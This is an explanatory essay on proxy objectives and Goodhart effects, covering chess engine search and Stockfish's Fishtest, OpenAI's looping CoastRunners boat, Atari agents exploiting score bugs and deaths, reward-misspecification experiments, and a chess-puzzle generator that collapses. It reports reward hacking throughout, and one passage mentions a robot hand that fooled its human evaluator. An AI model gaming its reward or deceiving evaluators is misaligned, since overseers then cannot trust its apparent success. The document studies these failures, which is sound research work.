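The simplest horizon errors come from stopping in the middle of an exchange. A one-ply search that considers capturing a protected rook with a queen counts the 5-point gain but misses the recapture, which loses the 9-point queen. Quiescence search fixes this by continuing with captures until the position is quiet. UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a set of lecture notes, describes the procedure. At the end of the main search, the player to move can either accept the static evaluation or try a capture, after which the other player has the same choice. Here the opponent recaptures because that changes the program's score from +5 to −4, so the program rejects the move. The procedure must end because the players eventually run out of pieces to capture.

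Quiescence search does not detect the trap, because it looks at captures and the pawn move that traps the bishop captures nothing. The search also lets a player stop capturing, which assumes that the player has a quiet move that keeps the position as good as it looks, but a player whose bishop cannot be saved has no such move.

Richard Greenblatt, who wrote the best-known program of the 1960s, added another check. Whenever his program found a new best line, it searched that line two half-moves further to see whether the advantage lasted. According to Berliner, this catches a threat that takes one move to carry out but misses threats that take two or more. A deeper search still misses threats that lie beyond its limit. In an example from UC Irvine, White's rook needs four moves to reach and capture a trapped bishop, and a program searching eight half-moves gives up a pawn to delay the capture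 beyond that depth.

Berliner concluded that programs of the existing type could not reach master level, and noted that they had hardly improved between 1968 and 1973. His own program, CAPS-II, used the same rules throughout its search and considered only about 1.5 to 3 moves per position, which let it look ten half-moves ahead when the best programs looked five ahead. It solved some deep problems that the others could not, but he acknowledged that it did not play complete games well.

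His forecast was wrong, although his interest in narrower and deeper searches was sound. Stockfish still searches a tree of moves and evaluates the positions where it stops, and it plays far better than any human. It drops or shortens unpromising lines and extends important ones, such as those with checks. Stockfish's developers report that version 15.1 considered on average only about 1.5 moves per half-move at depth 50, or roughly 640 million positions in total. A full search with 30 moves at each half-move would pass that number before completing the sixth. Because its search is selective, Stockfish can miss a short checkmate that a plain search would find at a lower depth.

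### Learning the evaluation instead of writing it

Programmers can also improve the proxy. An early paper, *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*, proposed calculating an evaluation's weights from chess positions of known value, and drew its data from master tournaments and matches. Arthur Samuel's 1959 checkers program learned while it played. As Sutton describes it, the program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one. If it rated a position at 0.2 and the next at 0.5, it raised its rating of the first. This helps when the later evaluation is more accurate, as it usually is near the end of a game, when the outcome is easier to judge. But if the results of finished games never correct the last evaluation, the program may only be making its ratings consistent with each other.

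Stockfish's developers gradually replaced their hand-made evaluation with a small neural network, and removed the last hand-made parts in Stockfish 16.1, released in 2024. For Stockfish 19, released in 2026, they trained the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero. Stockfish's network therefore learns largely from another engine's estimates, which can be wrong. The developers say that Stockfish 18 is much better than previous versions at evaluating fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw despite having fewer pieces. Counting pieces is misleading in such positions, and learned evaluations had trouble with them too.

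A Stockfish evaluation of 1.0 used to mean an advantage of one pawn. It now means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, based on games that Stockfish played against itself.

### How a change gets into Stockfish

Anyone can propose a change to Stockfish, but the change has to win games before it is accepted. The project uses its *get involved* page to recruit volunteers who lend their computers to Fishtest, which plays the test games. *Creating my first test* describes the usual procedure. The changed program plays the current one in very fast games, with 10 seconds per player plus 0.1 seconds per move. If it passes, it plays again with 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move. A developer whose change passes both tests can submit it for review, but the maintainers may still reject it, for example because it complicates the code for little benefit.

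Fishtest does not fix the number of games in advance. It uses a sequential test, which compares two hypotheses about the change as results come in. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, the hypotheses are a gain of 0 or 2 rating points in the first stage and 0.5 or 2.5 in the second. On the ordinary Elo scale, a 2-point advantage means an expected score of 50.3 per cent. (Fishtest uses a normalised version of the scale, so that the expected length of a test does not depend on how many games end in draws.)

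The test stops when the logarithm of the likelihood ratio reaches 2.94 or −2.94. A change passes when the results are about 19 times as likely under the higher hypothesis as under the lower one, and fails when the reverse is true. These limits keep the chance of wrongly passing a change at the lower hypothesis to about 5 per cent. A change that has no effect would pass the first stage about one time in 20 and the second less often, so it should get through both less than once in 400 attempts. Developers submit so many ideas that some useless ones will pass by luck, another case of regressional Goodhart, but the second stage removes most of them. Retesting changes that narrowly failed would give luck a larger role again, so the guide lets developers combine such changes and test them together, but only two at a time.

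Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest counts results by pairs of games, with five possible outcomes from two losses to two wins. In each pair, the programs play the same opening once from each side, so an opening that favours White helps both equally. This gives a reliable answer with fewer games.

A change that removes code has an easier test, since developers only need to show that it does no harm. In one of the guide's examples, a developer removed a small hand-made term that adjusted the network's evaluation according to the number of pawns. Without the term, Stockfish won 10,234 fast games and lost 10,021, then won 24,686 slower games and lost 24,547, with the rest drawn. It took 129,240 games in total to establish that Stockfish could do without the term.

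Developers also use game results to set numbers in the code, without needing a theory of why one value is better than another. To tune a parameter that currently equals 100, Fishtest might play two games between a version with 110 and a version with 90. If the version with 110 wins both, the parameter moves up slightly, perhaps to 100.2, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

### Fast games are also a proxy

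People use Stockfish to analyse positions for minutes or hours, and engines play tournaments at much slower speeds than Fishtest's. A change that helps in a ten-second game may help less in a long one, for instance if it corrects an error that a deeper search would have found anyway. Other changes may work better in long games, and the guide lets developers request longer games when they expect this. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records one such change from May 2026, a set of parameters that passed two tests at a very long time control, the first over 78,172 games.

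Ratings from the Computer Chess Index (2026) suggest that progress varies with the speed of play. Between versions 17.1 and 18, Stockfish gained 29 points in short games, none in long games and 19 in very long ones. Between versions 15 and 15.1, it gained 27 in short games and lost 9 in long ones. The list gives no margins of error with these figures, so differences this small may be partly noise.

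Each test also samples opponents narrowly, because it pits Stockfish against a nearly identical copy of itself. A weakness that both copies share may not cause either of them to lose. The starting positions are also unusual. Almost every game between top engines from a balanced opening ends in a draw, so testers can use openings that give one side a clear advantage, which produce more wins and losses. Stockfish's developers acknowledge that the measured difference in strength depends on the openings, the speed of play and the opponents.

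These proxies are much closer to the real goal than a piece count, because every test game ends in a win, loss or draw. Developers can also check one proxy against another by playing longer games, using different openings or entering tournaments against other engines.

### Why cheap results matter

Chess results were as exact in 1974 as they are now, but computers were too slow to play tens of thousands of games for every proposed change. Berliner found the horizon effect by working through individual positions. Today a developer who suspects that part of the evaluation is misleading can remove it and count the wins. If a change raises the evaluation but makes the program lose more games, the developer rejects it, even if nobody can explain what is wrong with it.

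Measuring a small difference in strength between two chess programs depends on the number of games as much as on the exactness of each result. If half the games are draws, it takes roughly 60,000 independent games to measure a 2-point Elo advantage with a standard error of 1 point. Computers can easily play that many games and apply the rules to each one. If people had to judge every outcome, they would need to make about 60,000 judgements, and any inconsistency between them would add to the error.

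Even then, the test detects only errors that lose points often enough. Suppose the evaluation misjudges a kind of fortress that comes up once in 10,000 games and loses half a point each time. Correcting the error would raise the average score by 0.005 percentage points, or about 0.03 Elo, which is far too little for these tests to detect. An opponent who knew how to reach that fortress could still use it in every game.

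## The CoastRunners boat that circled for points

When a 1970s chess program gave up a rook to delay losing its queen, its piece count reflected the damage a few moves later. But in CoastRunners, the score kept rising no matter how long OpenAI's boat circled for points instead of racing.

### What the agent did

Most people who play CoastRunners try to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game does not directly reward progress around the course, but gives players points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark for comparing learning programs on racing games.

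OpenAI's agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets, timing its laps to reach them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored more than a boat could by completing the course normally. Its average score was 20 per cent higher than that of human players, so someone who saw only the score might have thought the agent was better than people at racing.

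OpenAI's post does not specify the learning algorithm, the number of training runs, the number of human players, or whether those players were trying to score points or win the race. It therefore shows that training can produce a boat that circles in the lagoon, but not how often this happens. Jack Clark, who wrote the post with Dario Amodei, described the boat again nine years later in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025), where he remembered a single high-score barrel instead of three targets. The original post is probably more reliable because it dates from the time of the experiment.

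The team ran the experiment on Universe, software that lets a program play a game by looking at the screen and pressing keys. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Universe* (2016), describes how the company obtained rewards for small browser games made with Flash. These games stored their results in too many different ways for Universe to read them from memory, but many displayed a score, so OpenAI trained a neural network to read it from the screen. Only 100 of the first 1,000 Flash games had a reward function. This difficulty probably explains why OpenAI used the score in CoastRunners too.

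OpenAI later reported that it could not get good results from Universe, partly because reading the state of a game from the screen was often unreliable. But the boat's circling did not depend on a misread score, because circling in the lagoon earned more points than racing under the game's actual scoring.

### Why circling paid

Suppose each target is worth 100 points and all three reappear every 10 seconds (these numbers are invented). A boat that circles for two minutes completes 12 laps and earns 3,600 points. If completing the course in the same time earns 2,500 points, an agent trained to maximise its score should circle.

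If the targets took 15 seconds to reappear, the boat would complete only eight laps and earn 2,400 points, so racing would earn more points. The score would measure racing no better than before, but the agent would probably race, and OpenAI might never have noticed the problem.

A bonus for finishing might not solve the problem. With 10-second targets, the bonus would need to exceed 1,100 points to make racing better than two minutes of circling. If the boat could circle for five minutes, the bonus would need to exceed 6,500. Even then, the agent might learn to circle for as long as possible and finish just before time ran out.

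Among people who follow the course, better racers probably hit more targets, so score is correlated with skill. The agent found a way of playing in which this correlation fails, which makes this a case of extremal Goodhart. It stayed within the task boundary, since all it could do was play the game.

### A bonus that circling cannot increase

Krakovna and colleagues attribute the boat's behaviour to badly designed reward shaping. Reward shaping supplements the reward for reaching a goal with smaller rewards for steps towards it. In his lecture slides *Shaping* (2024), Parr compares this to teaching a dog to fetch slippers by first rewarding it just for going into the closet. He also describes how shaping can fail, as when a football-playing robot rewarded for getting the ball touches it repeatedly without ever trying to score.

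Randløv and Alstrøm ran into the same problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away.

Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the last one. The agent loses 1 point for each step between positions and earns 100 for the final step to the goal, so riding straight there from the first position earns 97. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward between positions, the direct ride earns 106. But a step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses only 1, so the agent can earn more than 106 by going back and forth for long enough.

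The designer can fix this by also taking away 3 points for every step back. Going forward and back then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without any bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this fix. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

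They proved that this bonus leaves the optimal policy unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal also has 9.

With γ = 1, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero. For a loop through states s₁, s₂, …, sₙ and back to s₁, the total is

[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(s₁) − Φ(sₙ)] = 0

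Over a full lap, each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the bonuses sum to zero. If three points in the lagoon had potentials of 0, 100 and 200, a lap would earn bonuses of +100, +100 and −200, so the boat would gain nothing by circling.

The target points in CoastRunners cannot come from potentials assigned to the boat's position and the targets, because a lap in the invented example returns both to where they were but earns 300 points. The score cannot serve as the potential either, even if it is counted as part of the state so that the boat never returns to the same state. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explains that whatever remains of the bonus at the end of a run must not depend on the agent's actions, and that designers usually ensure this by setting the final potential to zero. If the potential is the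 score, the last step then takes away every point the boat has collected.

With γ below 1, a single loop can earn a positive bonus, but Bahrpeyma shows that looping still cannot raise the total return. Suppose γ = 0.9, the starting state has a potential of −10 and the final state has a potential of 0. Going straight to the end earns a bonus of 0.9 × 0 + 10 = 10. A two-step loop back to the start earns 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. Each later loop earns 0.81 times as much as the one before, so an agent that loops forever earns a total bonus of 1.9 / (1 − 0.81) = 10, the same as an agent that goes straight to the end.

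For a given starting state, this kind of shaping adds the same constant to every policy's expected return, so it preserves the ranking of all policies, not just the optimal one. If the original reward was exact, the new one is too. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further knowledge of the environment, no other kind of bonus is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, as the target points would have been with a 15-second delay.

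Krakovna and colleagues' diagnosis only partly fits OpenAI's account. Shaping adds a bonus to a reward for the task, but OpenAI describes the game's score as the agent's reward and mentions no separate reward for finishing. Bahrpeyma distinguishes adding to a task reward from replacing it, and the theorem covers only additions. If OpenAI had turned the target points into a potential-based bonus without also adding a reward for finishing, every policy would have had the same expected return and the boat would have had nothing to learn.

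### Why not simply reward finishing first?

A reward of 1 for finishing first and 0 otherwise would be close to exact. It would ignore the boat's time and treat second place the same as last, but it would give the agent no reason to stay in the lagoon. However, such a sparse reward is hard to learn from. As OpenAI describes standard training, agents act at random through tens of millions of trials and learn to repeat whatever brings a reward.

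Suppose a course has 20 sections and a boat steering at random has a one-in-four chance of getting through each. It would finish about once in a trillion attempts, and win even less often. Every run that doesn't win earns 0, so training treats a boat that nearly finished the same as one that hit the first wall.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, notes that an agent has to reach the goal at least once before it can find the best policy. Many algorithms store an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. If those estimates start too low, the time needed to reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. This can happen when every estimate starts at 0 and only success earns a reward of 1. High initial estimates encourage the agent to try untried actions, and in a deterministic environment the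 time then grows only polynomially.

Wiewiora proved that a potential-based bonus has the same effect on Q-learning, a standard algorithm, as adding the potentials to its initial estimates. The bonus can therefore greatly speed up learning without changing which policy is best, but a badly chosen potential can slow learning down.

A good potential approximates the best return the agent can still get from each state. Klassen describes a grid where the agent loses 1 point per step and each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. A suitable potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which is −22.5 for a goal 18 squares away. For a boat race, the designer could use minus the estimated time left to the finish. The boat would then earn a bonus for moving along the course and lose it if it went back.

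To calculate this bonus, OpenAI would have needed the boat's position on the course, but Universe gave the agent only an image of the screen. The score was much easier to obtain. OpenAI may have been able to design a reward that was both nearly exact and easy to learn from, but that would have taken extra work for this one game. It had no apparent reason to do it while it believed that the score measured how well the boat raced.

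### How self-play makes wins less rare

In a two-player game, self-play reduces this problem without reward shaping. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves, but every game still had a winner, so even its first games gave the network examples of both wins and losses. If it had started by playing only against Lee Sedol, it would have lost every game and, like a boat that never finishes the race, learned very little.

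In self-play, the opponent also improves with the program, so neither side wins all the time and the results remain informative. Chess gives a weaker signal at first because random players often fail to deliver checkmate, so many of their games are drawn.

Self-play would not have been enough for CoastRunners if winning required crossing the finish line, because two untrained boats could drift until time ran out, leaving no winner. In Go, Tromp-Taylor scoring can determine a winner from any board, even one filled by random moves. A race between untrained boats could similarly go to whichever was further ahead at the time limit, but the designer would again need to measure their positions.

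### The remedies OpenAI proposed

In his 2025 speech, Clark says the boat is no different from a language model trained on a reward that correlates with being helpful in a conversation. Both learn from a proxy, but nobody has a test of helpfulness as clear as checking whether a boat has crossed the finish line. In a 2016 post, OpenAI suggests three methods that do not require a designer to write down the whole objective.

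One possible remedy is to have the agent imitate people. Almost all human players would try to complete the course, so an agent that copied them would too. OpenAI was already using recorded human play to give Universe agents sensible starting behaviour before training them further on a game's reward. If that reward were still the CoastRunners score, further training could lead the boat back to circling in the lagoon.

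People can also judge the agent's runs or share control with it. OpenAI thought a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling, which is plausible because anyone watching can tell the boat is not racing. Other failures are harder to see. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between it and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator.

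OpenAI's third suggestion was to train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward for a new one. Racing games usually have a finishing line, so the inferred reward might favour reaching it even if the score did not. OpenAI pointed out two weaknesses. If the training games penalise driving off the road only lightly, the agent might treat it as minor in a new setting where the stakes are much higher. And a neural network that infers the reward may give high rewards to some unusual situations that serve no sensible goal. Further training could then lead the agent to those situations, which designers would find harder to anticipate than the three targets in the lagoon.

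## Atari agents that exploited the game score

Researchers have tested learning algorithms on Atari console games far more often than on CoastRunners, and some of their agents also found unintended ways to collect points. Most of this work uses the Arcade Learning Environment, software that runs more than 60 of the games and gives an agent the screen image and any change in score.

Atari games became a standard test because they demand different skills through the same joystick. Pong needs only paddle control, while Montezuma's Revenge requires the player to navigate a maze of rooms. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) describes DeepMind's Deep Q-Network (DQN) as one of the first general methods to play many of the games reasonably well with a single network design and the same settings. The score also provides a ready-made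 reward in almost every game, so researchers don't have to design 60 separate rewards.

### How training changed the score

Researchers often trained these agents on a modified version of the game score. Winning a rally in Pong earns 1 point, while a gem in Montezuma's Revenge earns 1,000. DQN and many later methods clipped each reward to between −1 and 1 so that the same settings could handle such different scales. Atari points are whole numbers, so every gain counts as +1 and every loss as −1.

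Clipping can reverse the ranking of two policies. Toromanoff and colleagues explain that the best play in Bowling is a run of strikes, for which the game gives a single reward of 300. Clipping reduces that reward to 1. Knocking pins down one by one earns many small rewards that are also worth 1 each, so the agent learned to avoid strikes and spares. A poor policy that earned ten separate points would get a training return of 10, while a perfect game, which scores 300, would get a return of 1. The clipped reward is therefore only a proxy for the score, even if the score measures exactly what the designers want.

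Time limits also affect scores. Some researchers stopped each game after 5 minutes and others after 30. In Atlantis, where a trained agent never dies, the longer limit gives about six times the score. Toromanoff and colleagues effectively removed the limit and ended a game early only if five minutes passed without any reward. That rule ends games that have frozen, but not games in which an agent keeps collecting a small reward in a loop.

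DQN and several of its successors also ended each training game when the agent lost its first life, although their developers tested them on full games. Toromanoff and colleagues advise against ending training games early, because it gives the agent extra help learning to avoid death. But if the game continues after a death, an agent can sometimes raise its score by dying, as agents did in Qbert and Road Runner.

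The software also introduced errors. In Asterix, the score overflows at 1 million, and the emulator then returns a reward of −1 million. Toromanoff and colleagues saw their agent's recorded scores fall to random values below 1 million while it was playing almost perfectly.

### A million points from a bug in Qbert

In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of every cube. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (*Back to Basics*, 2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with an evolution strategy, a type of algorithm from the 1970s. Their program starts with a neural network of 1.7 million parameters and makes 798 copies, adding different random noise to each. Every copy plays one game. The program then combines the 50 highest-scoring copies into a new network, giving more weight to those with higher scores, and repeats.

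This method does not need clipping, because it uses only the order of the scores. Under Chrabaszcz and colleagues' weighting formula, the best copy contributes about 8 per cent of the new network's update, however large its lead. They also let games continue after an agent lost a life, so that it could learn strategies spanning several lives, and stopped each game after 25,000 steps.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained three agents per game, each on 400 processors for ten hours. One Qbert agent completed the first level and then began to jump from platform to platform, seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the platforms started to blink and the agent gained close to 1 million points before the step limit, without the game moving on to the second level.

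The same network scored low in 22 of its 30 test games. The best Qbert agent averaged 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million would contribute to a 30-game average. The other two agents averaged 16,673 and 5,137.

In another solution, the agent stopped trying to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it and then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed and died. The agent lost a life but earned enough points for an extra one, so it could repeat the trick, much as OpenAI's boat repeated its laps.

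Like the boat, both agents acted only within the game, and the million-point bug was part of the game itself. An agent restricted to legal moves can still have an inexact reward if the game awards points for the wrong sequence of moves. Go programs probably face less of this risk because the rules for scoring a finished board are short.

### Dying to repeat a level

In Road Runner, the player controls a bird that flees from a coyote and earns points by eating birdseed and knocking the coyote out. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, describe an exploit known from earlier research. The agent dies on purpose at a precise moment to repeat part of Level 1, where it earns more than on Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Clipping did not cause the exploit in their experiment, because they divided the points by 100 instead of clipping them.

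Saunders and colleagues tried to block deaths on Level 1 with a classifier trained on a person's decisions. After 16 million frames, the agent found a new version of the exploit, in which it waited for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen.

They call the exploit a local optimum that would never trap a human player. A local optimum is a policy that does better than similar policies but not as well as the best one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 2,000 points by repeating Level 1 and only 500 when it first tries Level 2, while a skilled player could earn 10,000 by going on. Small changes toward playing Level 2 lower the agent's reward at first, so training tends to push the agent back to Level 1.

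Toromanoff and colleagues trained Rainbow, a successor to DQN, and their own improved version of it on 61 games, and found other agents stuck in loops. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappear when the player changes level, and the agent learned to collect the same bonus repeatedly until time ran out. They saw very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham. In Kangaroo, clipping may have made the problem worse, because a large reward for reaching the next level would count no more than a small one.

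These loops did not produce good scores. On a scale where random play is 0 and the human world record is 100, the improved agent's median result over 58 games was 3.1. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists medians of about 50 for later methods.

### The treasure room in Montezuma's Revenge

In *Go-Explore*, Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) found a loop in Montezuma's Revenge that could produce very high scores. Rewards in this game are so rare that an agent acting at random seldom finds any. Their program, also called Go-Explore, records the places it has reached. It shrinks each screen to 11 by 8 pixels in eight shades of grey and treats screens that then look identical as the same place. For each place it stores the highest-scoring route, or the shortest of these if several tie. It then returns to a stored place, acts at random for up to 100 steps and records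 anything new.

Each level ends in a treasure room, where each gem is worth 1,000 points. The game normally moves the player to the next level after a while, but because of a bug, a specific sequence of actions prevents this, and new gems keep appearing. Go-Explore completed the first level in 57 of 100 runs, and in 51 of those 57 its highest-scoring route used the bug. Ecoffet and colleagues removed these routes before training a neural network on the others, so that the bug would not inflate their results.

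They gave a second version of the program some information about the game, including the current level, and made it explore more often from the highest level it had reached. This version spent less time on the bug. Training on its routes produced a network that completed 1,441 levels in its best game and scored 18,003,200 points, nearly 15 times the human world record of 1,219,200.

A later paper on the same method, *First return, then explore* (2020), describes an agent that learned to sacrifice lives. The agent lost no points when it died, and dying let it get past hazards or return to a room's entrance more quickly. But a bug in the emulator stops a player on the last life from reaching the next level, so the agent often got stuck in the treasure room. The researchers fixed this by ending the game at the first death.

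### Whether the agents failed

The Qbert agent that found the bug succeeded if the objective is to score points. Chrabaszcz and colleagues present its behaviour as a novel solution with an unprecedented score and list it among the paper's contributions. The training procedure selected networks for their scores and did not require them to complete levels.

The same defence does not work for the Bank Heist agent, which scored badly. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) cites the agent's loop as reward hacking, but Toromanoff and colleagues list it among the reasons for low scores. A better learning algorithm should abandon the loop, because other ways of playing earn more. In Qbert, a better algorithm might trigger the bug in all 30 test games instead of about eight. Better learning would therefore solve only the Bank Heist problem for a designer who wants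 the agent to play through the levels.

Researchers' reactions to an exploit can also reveal what they wanted. Ecoffet and colleagues call the treasure-room discovery amusing and note that finding bugs is useful to game developers, but they removed it from their results. They were using the game to test how well a program explores, and points from a single room are poor evidence of that.

In many Atari games, however, a higher score means better play. The best Pong agents that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained won every test game 21–0. Their best Breakout agent made a hole at the side of the brick wall and shot the ball through it, which scores many points quickly and clears the wall, which is the goal of the game. But Pan and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a Pong agent trained on a learned reward, rather than the game score, hit the ball back and forth instead of winning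 the point.

### Testing larger networks on flawed rewards

Pan and colleagues studied reward hacking more systematically by designing nine flawed rewards and training agents of varying capability on them. The four simulated tasks were driving some of the cars on a busy road, setting COVID restrictions for a city, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and flying a plane in the Atari game Riverraid. They also wrote a true reward for each task and used it only to evaluate the agents.

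| Task | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall as networks grew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Penalises acceleration too little | No |
| Traffic | Same | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Uses average speed instead of commuting time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Same | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes, suddenly |
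| COVID | Low economic, health and political costs | Gives health too little weight | No |
| COVID | Same | Ignores political costs | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | Points and smooth movement | Gives smoothness too little weight | No |
| Riverraid | Points | Rewards survival and penalises shooting | No |
| Insulin | Low expected cost to the patient | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes, gradually |

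In one traffic task, cars join a highway from a side road, and the agent controls some of them. Agents with smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped their cars before the merge.

Suppose nine cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges, all ten travel at 20 metres per second. If it stops, the other nine travel at 25 and the average speed rises to 22.5. Over a kilometre, every car's journey takes 50 seconds if the tenth merges. If the tenth car instead waits for five minutes and then drives at 25 metres per second, the average journey takes 70 seconds, even though the proxy, average speed, was higher while it waited.

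Because the drops are sudden, a developer who tested only the smaller networks could see good results and have no warning that a larger one would stop its cars. Pan and colleagues also compared the proxy and true rewards across 30 runs of each trained agent and found that they were usually positively correlated, even in tasks where reward hacking occurred. This can happen because a higher proxy reward can go with a higher true reward among runs of one policy, while training moves the agent to a different policy that does worse overall.

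Network size is only a rough measure of capability, so Pan and colleagues also varied the length of training, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. In Riverraid, longer training on the proxy that undervalued smooth movement first raised the true reward and then lowered it, although larger networks had not caused a drop. More precise control of the cars and more COVID testing also lowered the true reward, but neither clearly raised the proxy reward, so these results are weaker evidence that agents do more harm as they get better at maximising a proxy.

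The other Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks steered better and survived longer, which also earned them more points for passing checkpoints. But some agents exploited a bug that kept the plane still at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting or scoring.

Some of the drops in true reward depend on how Pan and colleagues defined it. In the insulin task, larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar, but the extra insulin they gave cost more than it saved in emergency visits. Many patients would still prefer the safer treatment. In the COVID task, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues counted this as worse because restrictions without visible illness might be unpopular. The stopped cars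 are a clearer failure because hardly anyone would prefer that outcome.

Pan and colleagues then tested whether a program could detect bad policies without access to the true reward. The program compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller network that people had already checked. On a scale where guessing scores 50 per cent and perfect detection scores 100, one version scored 88.9 on a traffic task but 45.2 on the COVID task. Every version they reported did poorly on at least one task.

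Pan and colleagues chose rewards they knew to be flawed, so the five failures out of nine do not show how often more capable agents will hack the rewards that developers normally use.

In a more recent result from Montezuma's Revenge, a stronger search method found a new exploit, although this was not a controlled comparison of the same kind. Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, developed a search that reached high scores in far fewer frames than Go-Explore. It runs several groups of game copies at once and moves any group with a lower score to the current leader's position. During their experiments, they discovered a previously undocumented bug. If the player carries a key and jumps from a rope onto a platform in the middle room, the game takes the key and awards points. The key in the first room eventually reappears, so the agent can fetch it and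 repeat the exploit forever.

With this search method, one group that found the loop could draw in all the others. Mhammedi and Cohan prevented this by writing a check that detects the bug on the screen and treats it as a death. They also discarded any test game with 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points, to exclude the older treasure-room bug. They could write both rules only because someone had already noticed the exploits.

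## A chess puzzle generator trained on a proxy for creativity

Chess differs from CoastRunners and the Atari games in many ways besides its reward, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference in behaviour the reward explains. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, a Google DeepMind study, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) kept the game and the engines but changed the objective. They trained a neural network to compose puzzles that people would find creative.

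A chess puzzle is a position in which the player to move must find the one good move. Stockfish can usually find that move but cannot measure whether people will enjoy looking for it, so the team built its reward from quantities that engines can measure.

The network has 200 million parameters and generates a position symbol by symbol, much as a language model generates a sentence. It first learned to imitate 4.4 million puzzles from Lichess, a chess website whose software extracts them from its users' games. It was then trained with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward for each complete position.

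### How a position earns a point

A position has to pass two tests to earn the reward. The first is uniqueness, since several good moves would spoil the puzzle. Stockfish evaluates the moves, and the program converts each evaluation into a winning chance between −1 and 1. The best move must beat the second best by at least 0.5. Selkee, Rissanen and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models*, reuse this test and give the conversion as

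w = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.00368c)) − 1

where c is the evaluation in hundredths of a pawn. If the best move is worth 4 pawns and the second best half a pawn, their winning chances are 0.63 and 0.09, and the position passes. If they are worth 9 and 5 pawns, the chances are 0.93 and 0.73. The position fails because both moves win easily.

The other test is counter-intuitiveness. Feng and colleagues approximate a player's first impression with a shallow engine search, which misses anything beyond its depth limit, and approximate the truth with a deep search. The conference version of the paper lists three ways to compare them. The first takes the difference between the two evaluations, the second adds up that difference as the search continues, and the third records when the search settles on its final answer.

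That last measure worked best. In Selkee and colleagues' notation, the score is

r = 0.8 · d/50 − 0.1 · m/9

where d is the depth at which Stockfish first finds the best move and m is the value of any piece that the move captures. The score must reach 0.1. A move that captures nothing passes if Stockfish needs a depth of at least 7 to find it. A move that captures a queen needs a depth of 13, because players look at such captures anyway.

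The team chose the weights, 0.8 and 0.1, using a hand-picked set of 84 positions, 39 of them counter-intuitive and 45 not. It then ranked another 41 positions by the score and measured average precision, which is 1 if every counter-intuitive position ranks above all the others. The score achieved 0.74, while a random ranking would get about 0.5. Since the team also used those 41 positions to choose between candidate formulas, 0.74 may be slightly too high.

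A position that passes both tests gets a reward of 1, any other legal position gets 0, and an illegal one gets −2. This reward is a proxy for creativity. On about 36,000 Lichess puzzles, the counter-intuitiveness score had a correlation of 0.34 with the puzzles' difficulty ratings but only 0.02 with their popularity among users.

### One puzzle, repeated

Feng and colleagues first trained the network with this reward and a small bonus for entropy, which measures how varied the network's output is. After several hundred training steps, the average reward rose sharply towards 1, so almost every position was passing both tests. But the network was producing the same puzzle over and over. Later in training, it produced mostly illegal positions.

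A larger entropy bonus prevented the collapse, but the network then crowded the board with pieces, and its reward never rose above 0.

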